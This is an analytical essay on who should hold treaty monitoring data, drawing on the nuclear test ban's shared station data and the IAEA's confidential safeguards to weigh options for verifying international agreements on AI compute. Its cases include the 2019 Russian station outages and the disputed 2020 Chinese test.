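# International Custody of Treaty Monitoring Data and the Sovereignty Claims of Host States

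## What it means to hold monitoring data outside a state's control

Monitoring data is the records that states and inspectors make to check whether a country complies with a treaty, such as seismometer readings, camera images and computing logs. A country that joins an arms control treaty often has to accept instruments or inspectors on its soil, and somebody has to hold the records they produce. Most records for a treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence would come from data centres, where companies run many thousands of specialised chips to train AI models and serve them to users.

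No such treaty is in force. The French-led safety declaration that Canada has joined is voluntary (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). At the UN Security Council, the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI (The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*). Researchers have gone further, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. However, it covers only their technical feasibility and leaves out "sovereignty frictions", on which who may keep the records will largely depend.

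Custody means physical or cryptographic control over a set of data. Outside custody gives that control to an international body, another state or a neutral third party, rather than leaving it with the monitored state alone. Suppose an inspector fits a power meter to a data centre that an American company runs in a Gulf state, and the meter writes a file every day. The Gulf state, as host, could keep the file, or the American government or an international body in Vienna could. One precedent for outside custody is the nuclear test ban, under which stations send their data to a centre in Vienna that shares it with every member. Another is nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds the data and keeps it from other states. A third is the Open Skies Treaty, under which the observing and observed states both hold the aerial images and any member can obtain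 them.

### Ownership, custody, access and judgement

Custody is easy to confuse with three other kinds of control: ownership, which is legal title to the record; access, which is the right to read it; and judgement, which is the authority to decide what it proves about compliance. Ownership and control can belong to different parties. Austria owns the Vienna premises of the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the test ban's monitoring, and lets them to the Commission for one schilling a year. The Commission's agreement with Austria (*Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization*, online copy, 2025) places the same premises under the Commission's "control and authority". Control of a data file can be divided among even more parties, as when a company owns it, an agency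 stores it, an inspector has the right to read a sample, and a council of states votes on what it means.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device at a data centre's uplink, the connection between its clusters of chips and the outside world, with taps that capture network traffic for later checking. Whoever builds and services the device determines whether it captures traffic faithfully, but the site's owner controls the cables, the power supply and access to the site, and could try to route traffic around the device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem for power sensors in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They suggest tamper-evident packaging and letting the owner inspect a random sample of the devices for hidden functions, an idea they take from the IAEA.

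If the record is then sent over a network, the host's telecoms companies can interrupt the transmission, even if encryption stops them from reading it. Baker and colleagues mention an alternative, also from IAEA practice, in which inspectors read device logs on site while the owner watches. In that case, the host can still control access to the record through the inspector's visa and entry pass.

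One party can also store monitoring data while another analyses it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, describes checks between rival states that engineers could retrofit to existing data centres. The checks draw random samples from records to which the monitored state has committed in advance. A cryptographic commitment is a short code computed from data that reveals nothing useful about the data but exposes any later change. The monitored state can therefore keep the records while another party holds the code and tests samples against it.

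Analysis ends in a finding, for instance that a cluster did more computing than its owner declared. Whether that is a breach is a political decision, which the analysts need not make. The test ban already divides responsibilities this way. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on coordinating solar geoengineering, describes how governments host the stations, the Vienna centre receives the raw data (the measurements as the sensor recorded them), and every signatory gets the full stream.

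### Two reasons for outside custody

One reason to hold monitoring data outside a state's control is to make cheating harder. A government that holds the only copy of the evidence against itself can edit it, lose it or refuse to hand it over. Sending each file to an archive abroad as soon as the sensor records it removes most of that opportunity. A cryptographic commitment costs less and exposes edits, but it doesn't prevent a host from refusing to open the file.

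The other reason is that the host might use the data against people at home. A file that shows which company trained which model, when, and for which customers would interest a censor, a security service, or a ministry that favours a particular national firm. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could "centralize information and power". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise acknowledges that others could misappropriate verification mechanisms for harmful ends. Outside custody would keep the file away from the government with police powers over the people in it.

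If the host keeps a readable copy of everything it sends abroad, storing the data abroad still protects against cheating, since the verifier (the state or body that checks compliance) can rely on its own copy. But it does not protect against domestic surveillance, because the host can still read the data and the foreign archive now can too. A promise to delete the local copy helps little, because nobody can prove that a copy no longer exists. The host cannot read a copy that it cannot decrypt, so who holds the keys matters more than where the data is stored.

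Outside custody also offers limited protection because operators already collect much of this data to run their buildings. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists the power draw of racks and clusters, chip utilisation and temperatures among the ordinary telemetry of an AI data centre, and a government can often order a company on its territory to produce such records, with or without a treaty. Outside custody therefore shields firms and citizens mainly where a record exists only because of the treaty. There could still be many such records. Some AI companies offer customers "zero data retention", and Baker and colleagues point out that checks which re-run past workloads need someone to store training data or users' prompts. If a treaty required these checks, it would create an archive that would not otherwise exist.

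### What host states can object

The oldest objection is that a state governs what happens on its territory, so it can decide whether to make an exception for an instrument that reports to foreigners. For AI, this claim is weaker than it sounds. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value. They call this an initial estimate from public data, but it suggests that many host states already share authority over their data centres with the US government, which can give orders to the companies that run the servers.

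Military secrecy is harder to dismiss. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that. They consider the trade-off between the openness that proves compliance and the secrecy that states think keeps them safe to be the central political challenge for some AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against placing data centres beside sensitive military installations, and following that advice might ease the trade-off. The draft treaty clause in *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, would have an international agency vary its methods with each site's likely use for AI and its sensitivity for national security. That would give a state with something to hide a strong incentive to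 call a site sensitive.

Companies, and governments on their behalf, will also object that monitoring could expose trade secrets. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has most of what the developer paid for. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore recommends having ways to verify chip workloads without exposing code, weights or training data.

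A host may also fear that the custodian will pass its data to rivals, either because the custodian's rules allow it or through a careless or planted employee. How much a rival could gain depends heavily on how much data leaves the site. Baker and colleagues note that a test which returns only "yes" or "no" reveals a single bit. A few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm or a little training data, while large model weights may take up terabytes. A host that would never export raw data might still agree to export test results.

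### Inviolable archives

International organisations address part of this fear through inviolability, a legal rule that a state may not search, seize or demand an organisation's archives. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) applies the rule to all documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. The words "held by it" extend the protection to files in the agency's custody that a state or a company still owns. A separate clause bars search and confiscation of the agency's property by "executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action", wording that the United Nations (1946) had already adopted for itself.

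The CTBTO's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Austrian officials may not enter the premises on official duty without the Executive Secretary's consent, which they may presume only in a fire or a life-threatening emergency. They also may not intercept the CTBTO's official communications, which it may encrypt. The International Criminal Court's equivalent article on archives is broader, covering documents "in whatever form" and "by whomsoever held", as well as material in transit. That wording would suit a custodian that rents space on a commercial server.

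These protections are promises that bind only the governments that made them. The IAEA's board invited members to accept the 1959 agreement "if they see fit". The CTBTO's agreement binds Austria as the seat state, the country where the data's holder has its offices, but does not bind a third country's intelligence service. Austria owes due diligence against intruders and police protection at the boundary of the premises. A clause about archives cannot physically stop spies from copying the archive over a network or soldiers from occupying the building, though they might be breaking other laws.

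Inviolability has two less obvious gaps. It does not cover the host's own duplicate, which the organisation neither owns nor holds. It also does not limit what the organisation does with the file, and the Austrian agreement even recognises the Commission's right to publish freely in the course of its work. A host worried about rivals therefore also needs confidentiality rules and encryption.

### The data an AI treaty could generate

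How much these gaps matter depends on what is in the archive. From least to most sensitive, a rough order runs as follows.

- Chip inventories would list how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. Part of this is already public knowledge. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, though it has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. The addresses are the sensitive part.
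- Power readings range from a few ordinary meters for a whole site to a sensor on each of thousands of chips. The finer the reading, the more it reveals. MIRI expects verifiers to learn which patterns of power draw and network activity go with innocuous use, and a hostile reader could learn the same patterns to see what a company is doing.
- Camera images would show whether anyone moves or opens equipment. Five of the eight proposals include tamper-proof cameras. The same pictures would show the layout of the building and the faces of its staff.
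- Network records come closer to the content of the work. The evidence in *A System Overview* could identify each forward pass (one run of an input through a model) and tie it to a particular machine and time. The paper treats this evidence as confidential because it contains business secrets and customer data.
- Training and usage logs hold the content itself: training data and the prompts that users typed. Baker and colleagues give medical records and classified intelligence as examples of what might be in them.

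Most of the remedies that Baker and colleagues list for the logs avoid outside custody. Data owners could keep their own records and submit them when asked, storage could stay in the owner's jurisdiction, or the operator could delete the data after a few days. The obstacle is trust rather than cost, since they put the overhead of storing usage data at around 0.01% or less of the cost of processing it. A treaty that requires only less intrusive data faces fewer difficulties, and a proposal from Uppsala University in AMC Insights (2026) tends toward this approach. Its monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export data, patterns in the use of cloud services and whatever telemetry companies volunteer, with on-site inspections as a second layer. Some of the more intrusive options are not ready anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and privacy-preserving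 verification among the tools that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require.

### Seven questions for any custody arrangement

The same questions apply to a seismic station, a camera in a nuclear plant, a surveillance aircraft and a network tap in a data centre.

1. Who runs the sensor? Its operator can blind it or feed it false input before the record reaches any archive.
2. Who receives the raw data? A party that gets only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.
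3. Does the host keep a copy, and can it read that copy?
4. Can the host stop the flow, by cutting a link, barring an inspector or leaving the treaty?
5. What follows if it does? Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. Without some such rule, silence may cost the host very little.
6. Who may use the data, and for what? Checking the treaty is one use; scientific research, criminal prosecution and military targeting are others.
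7. Who judges compliance: the body that holds the data, a vote of the members, or each state for itself?

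## The nuclear test ban: station data sent to Vienna and shared with every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists the nine: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

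The monitoring network operates even though the treaty has not entered into force. The signatories set up the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission in 1996 to build the network in advance, and the CTBTO still describes its operation as "provisional". Russia relied on that provisional status when its stations stopped sending data in 2019, and the same status limits what anyone can do about the American claim that China tested a weapon in 2020.

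### From the station to the archive

The network, called the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) counts 301 installed stations at the end of June 2025, of which 292 were certified as meeting the organisation's specifications. A February statement from the CTBTO (2026) gives 307 certified facilities out of 337, counting both stations and laboratories.

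Seismic stations record shaking in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. These stations can locate an explosion, but they cannot reliably show whether it was nuclear. The network's radionuclide stations look for evidence of that by sampling the air for radioactive particles and, at some sites, radioactive gases.

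The host state owns and runs the station. The CTBTO sets the specifications and schedules yearly calibrations, which local operators help carry out. Hosts also pay to maintain the auxiliary seismic stations, which supply extra detail about an event, while the CTBTO pays to authenticate and transmit their data.

A seismometer in Central Asia turns ground movement into a continuous stream of numbers, and the station's equipment adds a GPS timestamp and a digital signature. The signature is a code that the equipment computes from the data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from that equipment and that nobody has changed it since. Signing leaves the data readable, which suits a system built for sharing. It doesn't protect against someone disturbing the seismometer itself, because the equipment will also sign a false reading.

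The signed data then travels over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, mobile, internet and land links that should deliver it within seconds. Some stations connect to this network directly. Others first send their data through a national network or a national data centre, the institution a member state appoints to handle monitoring data, often its earthquake or radiation agency. Eight signatories ran their own subnetworks in 2025. A government that controls such a relay can withhold data, but it cannot alter the data undetected unless it also has the station's signing key.

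The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna stores all the station data in an archive that goes back more than two decades. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how software searches each station's data for signals and then identifies which signals from different stations came from the same event. Members receive automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, each based on data from more stations than the last. Analysts check the results by hand and issue a Reviewed Event Bulletin within about two days.

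Radionuclide results take longer because the wind must first carry the particles to a station, which can take days or weeks. A reviewed report follows about three days after the station collects its sample. Analysts then use weather data to trace where the air might have come from.

North Korea's tests show that the IDC can locate an event more precisely when more stations detect it. For the first test, in 2006, the IDC used data from 22 stations and narrowed the location to an area of 880 square kilometres. For the sixth, in 2017, it used data from 189 stations and narrowed the area to 109 square kilometres. The 2017 bomb was much bigger, and the network had grown since 2006.

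Members get the raw data as well as the bulletins. In mid-2025, about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states had access, while another 34 signatories had not yet set it up. The system distributes about 14 terabytes a year. Every member can get the same data, but a state without seismologists can do little with a raw waveform. To help such states, the CTBTO offers free analysis software and training, and it has trained more than 12,700 station operators and data centre staff since 1999.

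Gaps in the data are common. In 2024 the primary seismic stations delivered on average 87.8% of the data they should have, and the particle-sampling radionuclide stations 95.5%. Power cuts and rodents gnawing through cables cause some of the losses. A host that wanted to hide something for a day could blame an ordinary fault, and the CTBTO would struggle to disprove this from a single outage.

### What the treaty promises to hosts and to other members

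Article IV of the treaty requires members to supply data from their International Monitoring System stations and gives each of them access to all the data that reaches the International Data Centre. It also requires verification to respect the sovereignty of states and proceed "in the least intrusive manner possible". A state may protect sensitive sites and withhold confidential information unrelated to the treaty, but it may not interfere with the verification system. The organisation must request only the data it needs and protect what it learns about civil and military activities.

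Complete sharing and strict confidentiality, which would ordinarily conflict, are mostly compatible here because the sensors reveal so little about their surroundings. The treaty lists the stations by location, so no host is surprised by one, and an earthquake institute would collect much the same data for its own purposes. A seismometer can also detect a test from outside the test site. For example, a station in Kazakhstan can pick up an explosion in China, which has no power to switch the station off.

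That redundancy is the test ban's main protection against a host that withholds data, and it could not easily be reproduced in a network for monitoring AI. A power meter or network tap has to be inside the data centre it monitors, and no neighbour can take the same reading from across a border. The sharing rules might carry over to AI, but without the physical conditions that make them tolerable to hosts. Later sections take up a proposal for a monitoring network on this model.

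### Who decides whether a test took place

The IDC reports the time, location and strength of a seismic event, but does not rule on whether a state broke the treaty. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the states parties, meaning the states that have ratified the treaty (Osugi 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). The protocol also doesn't provide for the IDC to calculate an explosion's yield. The CTBTO describes the data as belonging to the member states and calls the final judgement their "prerogative".

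There are practical reasons for leaving the verdict to governments. They often have evidence that the organisation lacks, such as satellite pictures or intercepted conversations, and would not accept a verdict that ignored it. Accusing a nuclear power also has political consequences that a technical secretariat cannot manage, and the secretariat depends on the accused state to keep the stations on its territory running. If the IDC could rule that a host state had broken the treaty, some states would probably be less willing to host stations.

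The drawback is that nobody can settle a disagreement. When a signal is inconclusive, sharing the data widely makes the argument better informed, but two governments can still draw opposite conclusions from the same waveform and each cite the raw data.

### Inspectors' data and researchers' access

After the treaty enters into force, a state could request an on-site inspection, in which an international team would search an area for evidence of an explosion. Of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, 30 would have to agree. No such inspection has taken place, but the CTBTO has about 240 trained stand-in inspectors and has been preparing for a full-scale exercise in Namibia in 2026.

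Inspectors would walk around tunnels and military buildings, so the host gets much more say over what they record. The host may declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometres each. It may also limit radiation measurements to showing whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present, which keeps the full spectrum, and whatever it reveals about a weapon, out of the inspectors' notes. This resembles the yes-or-no tests that Baker and colleagues suggest for AI.

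The host then sees the draft report. It has 48 hours to comment and to identify data that it considers unrelated to the inspection and wants kept within the secretariat. All states parties receive the final report. The host can therefore object to the release of a photograph or a soil measurement, but it has no such opportunity with a seismogram. These inspection rules may be a closer precedent for AI than the rules for station data, because a data centre is more like a building that inspectors enter than a remote hillside with a seismometer.

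The treaty gives governments a right of access to the data but gives researchers none, although it states that its provisions do not restrict the exchange of data for science. A university seismologist usually has to go through a national data centre or sign an agreement with the CTBTO, which offers access to its archive through its virtual Data Exploitation Centre. Tsunami warning centres receive data in real time because lives depend on it. Some auxiliary seismic stations also belong to open scientific networks, so outsiders can download their recordings without going through the CTBTO.

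### August 2019: Russian stations stop transmitting

On 8 August 2019, something exploded at a Russian weapons test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. At least five people died, and radiation briefly rose in the city of Severodvinsk, 25 kilometres to the east. One seismic and three infrasound stations of the IMS registered the event. Russian officials said the accident involved an "isotope power source" in a liquid propulsion system. Outside analysts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik.

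Over the following days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, disclosed the first two outages on Twitter on 18 August and posted a computer model of where the wind would have carried any radioactive plume. The following table combines that model with the reported outages. Most of the table comes from the University of Vienna's running chronology, *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*.

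| Station | Modelled arrival of the plume | Reported silence | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August, 12:00 UTC | Silent by 18 August | No report by 20 August |
| Kirov | 11 August, 12:00 UTC | Silent by 18 August | No report by 20 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August, 18:00 UTC | Stopped on 13 August | No report by 20 August |
| Bilibino | Possibly 15–18 August; outside the map | Stopped on 13 August | Back by 19 August |
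| Peleduy | Not given | Silent before 19 August | Back by 19 August |

The model partly supports the suspicion that Russia wanted to hide the plume. Dubna and Kirov were the first stations in the plume's path, and Zalesovo stopped sending data on the day the plume was due. Bilibino fits less well, since it stopped at least two days before the plume could have reached it. That could have been a precaution or a fault it shared with another station.

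Stations in neighbouring countries were little help this time because the modelled plume reached no station outside Russia until 18 August, when it arrived at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. For the first ten days, the only radionuclide stations that could have sampled it were in Russia.

Reports differed on how many stations had gone silent. Zerbo first named two, Dubna and Kirov, and CNN added Bilibino and Zalesovo. RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) then reported that Peleduy and Bilibino had come back, and referred to "the other two" as if Peleduy had been among the original four. Peleduy was not one of those four, so the reports name five stations in total, which matches the count in Pollack's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019).

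Pollack reports that the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated the chance of five stations failing by coincidence within days of each other. Dalnoki-Veress found it "extraordinarily unlikely", and even less likely within days of a nearby radiological accident. His main assumption was that the failures were independent, meaning that a failure at one station did not make a failure at another more likely.

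Particle-sampling stations were out of action 4.5% of the time on average in 2024. If that rate applied to each station and outages were independent, the chance that five particular stations were all down at a given moment would be about one in 5.6 million. The treaty assigns Russia eight radionuclide stations, and the chance that at least five of the eight were down would be higher, at roughly one in 110,000. These estimates are only illustrative because they use worldwide data from a later year.

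The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the stations failed independently. Russian officials blamed network problems, and if the stations shared a relay, one fault there could have cut off all of them. The calculation rules out five separate accidents but not one common breakdown. But a common breakdown would have had to begin, by chance, in the days after a nuclear accident that Russia was reluctant to discuss. A deliberate decision seems more likely, though nobody has proved it.

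Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home, or to stop foreigners from working out the engine's design. The mix of isotopes in the air can reveal what kind of reactor produced them. Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, later reported detecting four isotopes in Severodvinsk: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. These confirmed that nuclear fission had taken place but revealed little else. A full set of measurements from the IMS stations might have revealed more, and every signatory would have received it.

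On 19 August, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling data", or sending the records from the days they had missed. He thanked the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation". The next day, the CTBTO didn't comment on the stations that were still not sending data.

Backfilling, or sending stored data after an outage, restores the archive, but the late data is less trustworthy than live data. A host has much more time to interfere during a week-long outage than when data is transmitted live. A valid signature does not show that the station drew in outside air throughout, or that the right filter was in the detector. To trust the data from the gap, the verifier would need another check on the sensor, such as a camera or a seal.

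### Was Russia free to stop?

Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the news agency Interfax that Russia sent radiation data to the CTBTO voluntarily and that the accident did not concern the organisation. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said he did not know whom the stations reported to.

Ryabkov's first point is mostly right legally. The duty to supply data is in a treaty that has not entered into force, as the University of Vienna concedes while criticising Russia's conduct. Zerbo himself referred to the network's "provisional operation status" in his message of thanks. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has ratified a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force, unless entry into force is "unduly delayed". Russia had ratified the CTBT by then, but a lawyer could argue that a wait of more than twenty years is an undue delay.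 Even if the duty still applied, a few days without radionuclide data would hardly defeat the purpose of a ban on nuclear explosions.

A host can also have duties under a facility agreement, a separate contract with the CTBTO about the stations on its territory. The organisation had signed these agreements with 50 of its 89 host states by July 2023, and 42 were in force. They help, for example, to get spare parts through customs without delay or tax. If an AI treaty took years to ratify, bilateral contracts like these could make data transmission binding sooner.

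The second point, that the accident was outside the CTBTO's remit, has some force, because the treaty limits verification to nuclear explosions and Nyonoksa was almost certainly not a nuclear test. Russia could say that it was protecting a military secret unrelated to the treaty. But a radionuclide sample has to be analysed before anyone can use it to tell a reactor accident from a test. If a host may withhold whatever it considers irrelevant, it decides what evidence the other members see, and they cannot check its decision. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association accepted that Russia probably wanted to hide a missile engine but said this was "not a legitimate reason" to cut off the data.

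If the treaty entered into force, it would require states to transmit station data and forbid them to interfere with the network. It would still let a state protect confidential information unrelated to the ban, so a state could make the same argument again. When Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, Russia faced bad publicity and suspicion but no formal penalty. Most of the suspicion concerned a missile that Putin had already publicized.

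### China's stations

China's record is less clear. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026), the US State Department said in a 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. A CTBTO spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal in April 2020 that China's five stations had stopped transmitting data in 2018 but had transmitted without interruption since the end of August 2019.

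That interruption overlaps with a period that the United States had complained about. The State Department's 2019 compliance report said China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The overlap proves nothing by itself. China had the same legal freedom as Russia to stop sending data, and a long interruption suggests an administrative or political dispute more than an attempt to hide a particular explosion. But anyone examining the 2018 allegation must do so without part of the archive. The alleged test of June 2020 came ten months after the stations had resumed sending data.

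### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the US under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy becomes seismic waves. He also said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes.

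The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, replied the same day. He said that the IMS had detected no event on the date in question "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO 2026). He added that the network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

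Soon afterwards, on 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement to rebut the Americans (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Floyd had said only that the network detected nothing resembling a test. For a small or muffled explosion, that is close to saying that the network could not determine whether a test had taken place. A statement by the organisation that holds the data can be taken as a verdict even when the organisation has no authority to give one.

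On 17 February, the United States gave enough detail about its claim for others to check it. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told an audience at the Hudson Institute that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything else. The station, at Makanchi, is part of the IMS, so every signatory with an account could look at the same recording.

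That day, Floyd issued a second CTBTO statement. He said the IMS had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 09:18 UTC, and gave coordinates for both. He said they were far below 500 tonnes and that nobody could confidently assess their cause "with this data alone". Osugi finds it odd that he mentioned the events only after eleven days, and wonders whether the Americans had contacted the secretariat. The two statements are compatible, but the first would have misled fewer people if it had mentioned that the network had detected something.

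#### What independent seismologists could check

NORSAR, the foundation that acts as Norway's national data centre, examined the data independently. In a release of 19 February, which Liang quotes, it confirmed a small signal at 09:18 from the region of Lop Nur. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull rock in the direction they travel, were strong relative to its shear waves, which move rock from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but a natural earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

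In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, said the evidence was not "strong" or "conclusive". He thought the event was equivalent to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT if it was an ordinary, undamped explosion, and Osugi gives NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes.

The estimated yield depends heavily on whether China used a cavity. A 2012 US National Academies report, cited by Liang, estimated that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, compared with 70 in salt. China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur. Multiplying NORSAR's range by the hard-rock factors gives a real yield of 60 to 600 tonnes. The American account is therefore physically possible, but a few tonnes of ordinary explosive or a small earthquake could also have made the same signal.

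The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's two sets of coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. If accurate, they would count against the second jolt having come from a cavity collapsing after the first. But a single station cannot fix a position precisely, so the coordinates are weak evidence.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the Russian seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) reprocessed the raw IMS data for three days around the alleged test. He used waveform cross-correlation, which compares incoming data with recordings of known earlier events and looks for a match in shape, rather than waiting for a signal to rise above the background noise. It can find events about ten times smaller than the usual methods can.

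Kitov used 76 past events as templates and found 30 events in the region: 12 on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which points to mining and other industry. They also lay mainly in places already known to be active. The software produced this list automatically, and no analyst has reviewed it. Kitov does not single out an event at 09:18, so his results neither directly support nor directly undermine Yeaw's claim. They do show that the area has many small events that someone relying on a single station could mistake for a test.

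Kitov's account also shows why members need the raw data as well as the bulletin. The IDC's reviewed bulletin for those days lists only one event in the region, at 10:38 on 22 June, with a magnitude of 3.87, which he considers too strong for anybody to mistake for a hidden test. The bulletin omits the two small events at 09:18, so a state that received only bulletins would have had no record of the signal the Americans based their case on. Because the archive held the waveforms, NORSAR could examine them more than five years later, and it declined to endorse either government.

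#### Why the shared data did not settle it

The governments have not changed their positions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026) records another denial, calling the accusation "entirely groundless". The Berlin research institute SWP (2026) accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive, but finds that Beijing has given no convincing explanation and advises Germany to take the possibility of a violation seriously. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether Washington had further intelligence. If it does, others can see only the part of the American evidence that is in the shared archive.

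Mukhatzhanova and Alvira point out that the United States cannot demand clarification from China through the CTBTO, or request an inspection of the area, until the treaty enters into force. They add that the years since 2020 make any search harder. Ratification is not close. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the annual test ban resolution in a General Assembly committee, saying that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification. It is instead working to improve its own ability to detect small tests, and set off an underground chemical explosion for that purpose on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

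Better seismic data on the 2020 event probably exists already. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), the geophysicist Paul Richards says that recordings from more stations could settle the matter, and that seismologists in China "surely have such data sets". The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, some presumably much nearer to Lop Nur than Makanchi. These seismometers are not part of the IMS, outsiders can see very little of their data, and the treaty would not require China to share it even if it were in force.

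## Nuclear safeguards: data held by the agency and kept from other states

The IAEA gives governments its conclusions about other states but withholds nearly all the data behind them, which is almost the opposite of the test ban organisation's practice. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must accept safeguards, the measures by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They send the agency accounts of their uranium and plutonium and details of how their plants are built, and they let in its inspectors and cameras.

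Secrecy is easier to justify for safeguards data than for seismograms. The layout of an enrichment plant is commercially valuable to competitors and could help a third country make bomb material, so even the states most suspicious of a plant have a reason not to want its drawings shared. Records from inside an AI data centre could be sensitive in both ways, since stolen model weights might be valuable to a rival company and dangerous if misused.

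In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### What the agency promises

Most safeguards agreements follow a template from 1972, INFCIRC/153. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces it alongside a set of rules from the 1960s. Paragraph 5 of the template requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also bars the agency from publishing what it learns through safeguards or passing it to any state, organisation or person.

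The agency promises a host state that its file will not circulate freely, but there are two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's duties require. The Board may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states concerned agree. Because the Board consists of 35 governments, which may include the host's rivals, the first exception allows the agency to show them parts of the file if it thinks the Board needs to know.

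The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement based on a 1997 model called INFCIRC/540, added to these duties. Members negotiated it after inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. It gives the agency more information and wider access, which made governments more anxious about leaks. According to an IAEA account of the drafting, the Board wanted strict confidentiality to cover the whole verification process as well as the information received.

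Article 15 of the model protocol requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, staff employment terms on secrecy, and procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically, so the member states set the standard that the agency's staff must meet.

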